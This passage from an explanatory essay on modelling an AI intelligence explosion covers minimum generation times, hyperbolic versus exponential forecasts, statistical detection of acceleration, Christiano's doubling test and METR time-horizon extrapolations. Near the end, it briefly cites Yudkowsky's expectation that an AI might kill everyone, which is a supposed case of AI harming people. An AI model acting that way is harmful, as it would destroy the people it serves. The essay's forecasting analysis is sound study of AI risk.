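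The speed needn't double each time for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Ord credits Moravec with finding that a quadratic speed-up is enough, but a linear one isn't. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their sum is infinite. If it is n² times as fast, they take 2 years, 1/2, 2/9 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years.

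A physical delay stops either version. Somebody has to manufacture and test each new chip, and researchers who think a thousand times as fast still have to wait for the factory. Let each generation take

T = w + s/A

where A is the speed of the machines compared with the start, s is the research time at the starting speed and w is the wait, which faster thinking can't shorten. The table compares two years of pure research with 21 months of research plus a three-month wait.

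| Doubling | No wait (months) | Three-month wait (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 13.5 |
| Third | 6 | 8.3 |
| Fourth | 3 | 5.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Tenth | 0.05 | 3.0 |

After four years, when the machines in the middle column become infinitely fast, those in the last column have doubled in speed three times. Their growth then approaches one doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. Ord expects a similar pattern with AI systems that shorten the training of their successors. The gains may be large for a while, but training time would reach some minimum.

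In practice, the length of the minimum wait matters more than whether one exists. A one-day minimum would rule out a singularity just as a longer one would, but the machines would eventually double in speed every day, becoming about a billion times faster in a month.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion with a minimum generation time might pass through four phases:

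1. Human researchers set the pace, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and AI improves exponentially again, much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off.

Progress could stop well below the limits of intelligence. Possible causes, according to Ord, include the limits of silicon chips, the limits of the neural networks that could run on them, and gaps in the training data.

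The wait also gives the model a crossover size. Without the wait, Solomonoff's doublings follow a scale-free rule in which each takes half as long as the last, whether A is 1 or a million. Adding it creates a size, A = s/w, at which research and waiting take equal time, which is 7 in the example. Growth is almost hyperbolic well below that size and almost exponential well above it. A crossover size also appears when inventors combine ideas in pairs, but there growth becomes more explosive as A passes it, while here it becomes less so. Someone who knew the research time and the wait could calculate in advance where the acceleration would fade.

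A similar correction exists for von Foerster's population hyperbola, which by 2020 required the population to double about every five years, far less than a human generation. Sandberg reports that Kapitza removed the singularity by allowing for the finite pace of human reproduction, and that the revised model puts the turning point of world population growth in 2000. The revised curve has a sensible shape, but biological limits don't explain the actual slowdown, because families chose to have fewer children long before they reached those limits. AI progress might likewise slow for some other reason before the generation time reaches its minimum.

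The third phase also assumes that each round improves AI by a constant proportion, which a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee. If each round added only a constant amount, growth would become linear. If the proportional gain kept rising, as it would in the models of automated research with returns above 1, growth would stay super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length, as in the table of one-year rounds. Ord finds a constant proportion quite plausible but offers no evidence for it, and he allows for other patterns. A minimum generation time prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but the returns to research still determine whether the growth rate keeps rising.

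### What survives a change of measure

Under the A log A law, A grows super-exponentially, but its logarithm grows at a constant 4.3% a year in the worked example, so anyone who recorded log A would report ordinary exponential growth. A change of scale can therefore turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth.

Singularities depend less on the choice of measure. If A goes to infinity at some date, log A goes to infinity at the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does, and if one measure has a singularity, all similar measures have one at the same date. The choice between a measure and its logarithm therefore matters less in theory, but in practice the logarithm could hide the approach of a singularity almost completely. If A equals 1 divided by the years remaining, its natural logarithm is 5.9 with a day left and only 17.3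 with a second left.

Some measures of the same progress grow differently because one has a maximum and the other doesn't. If a system fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month, it averages 10 tasks per failure at first, 20 after five months, 100 after nine, and infinitely many after ten. The number of tasks per failure follows a hyperbola with a singularity at ten months, even though reliability has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

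Ord compares this to singularities in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates can remove, and another at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates and could be removed by changing them. An infinite time between failures is also removable, because it disappears when the percentage of correct answers is plotted instead.

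METR's time horizon is a similar measure. A system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in the tests with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be unable to keep learning on the job or to learn from few examples, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. Ord adds that a longer horizon is unlikely by itself to make the generation time collapse, because the horizon measures the length of tasks and the feedback loop depends on speed.

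Most models of automated research describe growth in efficiency. But much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, current methods might fail in fields where computers can't check answers. People could therefore remain better than AI at some kinds of thinking even after an efficiency singularity.

### Constant speed-ups and loops of different lengths

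Ord's theorem doesn't rule out fast progress or make it safe. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. The curve would keep its shape, with no singularity and no super-exponential phase. The theorem also doesn't rule out the more extreme case Solomonoff imagined, a scientific community a hundred times as large as the one he knew. He asked his readers to picture a single year that introduced relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and large computers.

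The theorem also describes a single sequence of rounds, while AI improves through several loops at once. In Ord's examples, a loop takes seconds for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, months for better training methods, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the finest chips. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* likewise puts the shortest delays in software, where new models must be trained, and the longest in chip production, where new factories must be built.

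The overall pace depends on how much improvement the short loops can produce on their own. If an AI could at most double its abilities by rewriting its own software, it would do so within hours of each new model's release and then improve no further until the next model months later, so the slow loop would set the average pace. Ord expects this, because each very short loop improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research. But if a short loop kept finding large improvements, progress would no longer have to wait months for a new model to be trained. AI might also shorten the slow loops, for instance by finding ways to update a model without retraining it from scratch. Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, separately for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it practises on problems with checkable answers.

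## What each view implies for forecasts

Forecasters can extend the same record of past growth in different ways. Those who expect exponential growth draw a straight line on a logarithmic plot and expect no special date. Those who expect hyperbolic growth measure how much shorter each doubling was than the last and extend that pattern to a date by which infinitely many doublings would be complete. Those who expect a threshold extend the line only as far as the threshold, which may be hard to locate from past data.

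### Three rules applied to one series

Suppose an index of some technology starts at 1 and doubles three times, first in 25 months, then in 20, then in 16. It now stands at 8.

- Under the exponential rule, the average doubling time of 20.3 months continues.
- Under the hyperbolic rule, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, which corresponds to a p of 1.32. The next doubling takes 12.8 months, and all future doublings together take 64.
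- Under the threshold rule, the average pace continues until the index reaches a critical level, where a feedback loop starts and the doubling time drops to two months. The record fits a critical level of 20 just as well as one of 100.

| Months from now | Exponential | Hyperbola | Threshold at 20 | Threshold at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 18 | 34 | 18 | 18 |
| 36 | 27 | 104 | 470 | 27 |
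| 48 | 41 | 590 | 30,000 | 41 |
| 60 | 62 | 44,000 | 1.9 million | 62 |

After a year the highest forecast is about a quarter above the lowest, but after five years it is about 30,000 times as high. Forecasts also depend on choices within a rule. Using the latest doubling time, 16 months, instead of the average raises the five-year exponential forecast from 62 to 108.

Both of the simpler rules have failed to predict world output. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* uses Brad De Long's estimates to list how long each doubling took from AD 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. On average, each doubling took about 55% as long as the one before. Someone who extended that pattern in 1975 would have expected the next doubling by 1983 and infinite output by about 1993, but the next doubling took 20 years. Someone who applied the exponential rule in 1765, just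 after a 200-year doubling, would have expected one more doubling by 1965, but there had been four by 1960.

The date a hyperbolic forecast gives also depends on which data points the forecaster uses. *1960* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots doubling times over a longer period and finds a nearly straight line pointing to the early twenty-first century rather than 1993. Von Foerster's population curve gave 2026.

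### How many improvements reveal acceleration

The formula that Li and colleagues derived for telling steady growth from accelerating growth comes from a model in which progress consists of separate improvements of equal size that arrive at random times. Under steady growth the average rate of arrival stays constant, and under accelerating growth each improvement raises it. If the observer accepts the same small chance of error either way, the number of improvements required is about

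n = (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the accepted chance of error, so it is 1.645 for a 5% chance. The quantity ℓ is how much each improvement adds to the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. For improvements of proportional size h, it equals (p − 1) ln(1 + h).

With p = 1.39 and improvements of 1%, ℓ is 0.0039, so each improvement shortens the average wait for the next by about 0.4%. The formula then gives 129 improvements, compared with 29 for improvements of 10%. The exact minimum is one higher in both cases.

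The power of two thirds comes from how evidence accumulates. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has changed by kℓ, and the next wait adds evidence proportional to (kℓ)². Over n improvements, the total evidence so grows roughly as ℓ²n³. If ℓ is half as large, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements for the same evidence.

The next table gives the exact minimums. The times assume that progress starts at a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months, the starting pace Chan and colleagues used for software.

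| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Total growth by then | Average months of observation | Average months left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Frequent small improvements give an earlier warning than rare large ones, even though the observer needs far more of them. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts of AI.

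A real observer would do worse, because the formula assumes an observer who knows the original rate of arrival and the exact strength of the acceleration, and who sees every improvement. Li and colleagues expect that an observer who didn't know the original rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. Improvements are also hard to count. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues note that the number of manuscripts can't be treated as the number of independent breakthroughs.

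The calculation assumes that any acceleration begins with the first observation. If there is a threshold, acceleration would begin partway through the record. An observer who knew the date of the threshold and the earlier growth rate would still need to see the same number of improvements after that date, because earlier improvements would carry no information about what followed. An observer who didn't know the date would need to see more.

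### How much time remains

In the model of Li and colleagues, the absolute error in the forecast date of the singularity shrinks as the singularity approaches, but the error as a proportion of the time left doesn't. If p is 1.39 and each improvement is a doubling, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times.

When a doubling takes a year, the singularity is about 51 months away on average, with a range of 26 to 85 months. When a doubling takes a month, the average is a little over four months, with a range of two to seven. The top of the range is always 3.3 times the bottom, because the process after each improvement is statistically a faster copy of the whole. This self-similarity, which is also why a hyperbola has no special size, keeps forecasts from becoming more precise relative to the time remaining.

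The forecast range is wider when progress comes in larger steps. Starting from a 4.5-month pace, the 90% range for the time until the singularity is 15.5 to 17.9 months with steps of 1%, 9.7 to 31.9 months with doublings, and about 7 months to almost five years with tenfold improvements.

All these ranges assume that the forecaster knows p, which nobody does in practice, and values just above 1 imply extremely long waits. One published 90% range for the returns to research, r, runs from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues spread probability over that range for illustration and got a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, even though a singularity always occurs in the model when r is above 1.

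### Local measurements and the eventual course

Ord argues that even exact measurements could not confirm or rule out an eventual singularity unless the forecaster assumed a particular type of growth law. Whether A reaches infinity depends on how fast it grows at every size, including sizes nobody has seen. Growth that is slow over one range can be much faster over another.

In his example, a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. But the early growth looks like a hyperbola approaching a singularity. A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to the growth rates of the two latest months would predict a singularity in month 3 after the second month, month 5 after the third, month 19 after the tenth and month 39 after the twentieth. Each passing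 month would move the predicted date two months later.

Forecasters can check this by recording the date each new fit gives. If the date keeps moving later, growth is not following the hyperbola. If it stays the same, the hyperbola fits so far, though growth may still reach a ceiling or a minimum generation time. Ord does treat returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and he recommends watching how the returns change as well as their current level. For a forecast of the next two years, the recent growth rate and its trend may be enough, since the behaviour of A near infinity doesn't affect growth over that period.

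### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require a growth law. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. If the four-year doubling comes first, people will see an economic upheaval before the fastest growth begins. Christiano put the chance that the four-year doubling won't come first at about 30%.

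Any hyperbola with p up to 3 passes the test. With p = 2, the four-year doubling runs from eight to four years before the singularity, and the one-year doubling starts two years before it. With p = 3, the one-year doubling starts just as the four-year doubling finishes. Roodman's estimate of 1.55 for world product is well below this limit. Failing the test would therefore require growth to accelerate more abruptly than it has in the historical record, for example through a change in the growth law. The test does little to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth, because steady 3% growth would never produce either doubling.

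AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both in prehistory. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, apparently without first doubling over a 24,000-year period. Christiano suspected that better data would make these accelerations look more gradual, but estimates for that period are too uncertain to show whether this is true.

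World output may also be a poor measure of progress in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that improves gradually but is too small to affect the economy until shortly before it dominates it. A reply to that post works out the timing if AI could substitute perfectly for people. If AI's output tripled every year, the economy would first double in a single year when AI went from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. In the previous four years, AI's rise from almost nothing to matching people, together with ordinary growth, would have more than doubled the economy, so it would only just pass the test of doubling over four years before doubling in one. If AI's output rose tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people, and the economy would have grown by only about a quarter in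 the previous four years.

Yudkowsky objected that economic growth might never reflect the change. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he said he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. By the time the test could distinguish that outcome from a long period of gradual progress, it would be too late to matter.

Public forecasts have been close to evenly split. In April 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) was 57% in favour of the four-year doubling coming first. In October 2025, the forecast on WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (2020) was 43%, so many of those forecasters evidently doubted that growth would speed up so much by mid-century.

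### Base rates and early-warning statistics

Forecasters who expect a jump can start from how often jumps have happened. Grace's survey found about one large, robust jump per thousand years in each trend, which gives a chance of 1% per decade. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, counted technologies instead of years and estimated that about 24% of them had shown a discontinuity. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, thought a figure closer to 5% was a better starting point for a jump in AI around human level, because the field was already about sixty years old, he saw nothing in it like the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and a jump at one particular level is less likely than a jump at any level.

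The figures differ partly because they answer different questions. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same discussion, thought base rates deserved little weight compared with the mechanism. To predict the power of the first nuclear bomb, a physicist had to study fission and could learn nothing from the first steam engine. Studying the mechanism works well when somebody can do the calculation, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

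Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to detect tipping points from the fluctuations that precede them. A system far from a tipping point recovers quickly from a disturbance, and one close to it recovers slowly, much as Fermi's pile responded more slowly near its critical point. The simplest model is

x_(t+1) = ax_t + random shock

where x is the distance from a stable state and a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. As a approaches 1, each observation resembles the previous one more closely, and the fluctuations grow. Their variance is 1/(1 − a²) times that of the shocks, which comes to 1.3 times at a = 0.5, 5.3 times at a = 0.9 and 50 times at a = 0.99. Rising variance and rising correlation between successive observations are therefore the standard warning signs.

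Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested these warning signs in a Wisconsin lake in 2011. They gradually added largemouth bass until these predators dominated the food web, and compared the lake with an undisturbed one nearby. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The method has failed elsewhere. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen examined Greenland ice cores that record abrupt warmings during the last ice age and found no warning signs before the warmings. They concluded that random fluctuations had pushed the climate from one state to another, which can happen without a gradual loss of stability. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that researchers usually choose systems to study because those systems collapsed. Systems that collapsed by chance can show apparent warning signs even though no tipping point was approaching.

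Predicting when a tipping point will occur is even harder. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse around the middle of this century. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the estimated date could fall anywhere from 2050 to 8065, depending on the data and assumptions used.

These statistics work poorly for technology because they require a system that returns to a stable state. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, shocks never fade, so a is already 1 and can't rise as a warning. The method also needs many observations. With 50 observations and a true a of 0.8, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.08, enough to hide most of a rise to 0.9. The leading AI companies release far fewer than 50 frontier models a year.

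### Curves in current forecasts

METR fits exponentials to its time horizons. A horizon of 16 hours would have to double seven times to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. The table shows how long that would take at each of METR's three doubling times and on one accelerating curve.

| Assumption | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days, the trend since 2019 | 3.7 years |
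| Doubling every 131 days, the trend since 2023 | 2.5 years |
| Doubling every 89 days, the trend since 2024 | 1.7 years |
| First doubling in 89 days, each later one 10% shorter | 1.3 years |

Over this range, the choice of starting year moves the date by two years, while replacing the fastest exponential with an accelerating curve moves it by about five months. The type of curve matters more further out, because the horizon becomes infinite after 2.4 years on the accelerating curve but never does on an exponential.

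In its original forecast, AI Futures, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. It reasoned that moving from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. That is plausible, but METR's current tasks are too short to test it. In April 2026 the group put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, longer than METR's 89 days.

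The same choice arises with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Another 30 points would take two years at the pace since 2024, but almost four at the earlier pace. Anyone who extends the recent trend assumes that the 2024 change of pace will last and that there won't be another.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for dates and lets them choose the curve. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, in 2047, provided that it arrives before 2100. These dates are two decades later than those in the table, but the institute also uses a much stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The choice of curve therefore can't fully explain the difference. The institute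 thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Preparing early or waiting for warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act before anything looks alarming. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that there could be a dozen missing pieces, any of which might let one company's AI pull far ahead once it was found. The book also repeats a saying that people can react to exponential change only too early or too late. In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano instead expected smaller warnings first. He expected AI to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year before it was powerful enough to double the economy in a year, probably some years before.

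The disagreement affects what people should work on now. If Christiano is right, governments and companies will be able to learn from less powerful systems, and building institutions that can respond is worthwhile. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the danger may be no more obvious shortly before the threshold than it is today, so researchers must solve the technical problems in advance.

The calculations of Li and colleagues support early preparation even if there is no threshold. In all four of their cases, a twelve-month response that begins only once the acceleration is statistically clear would probably not finish before the singularity. If improvements come as doublings, a twelve-month response has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The examples begin at 4.5 months, so even a response that started immediately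 would have less than a 95% chance.

But those figures rest on the assumption that p = 1.39. If r is below 1, no singularity follows, and costly preparations for one would be wasted. Since Yudkowsky and Soares don't say where a threshold lies, their argument can't show how early we would need to act. Given this uncertainty, cheap measures, such as requiring companies to report their generation times, are easier to justify than expensive ones.

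Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. Suppose a government decides to act when the doubling time in the invented series falls below six months. On the hyperbola, this happens about 26 months before the singularity, which leaves time for a one-year response. With a threshold at 20, the doubling time drops straight from 20 months to two. The government would learn of the change only after the index had doubled to 40, and the index would reach 1,000 about nine months later. To act sooner, it would need to measure whatever causes the threshold, as Fermi did when he tracked his pile's approach to the critical size.
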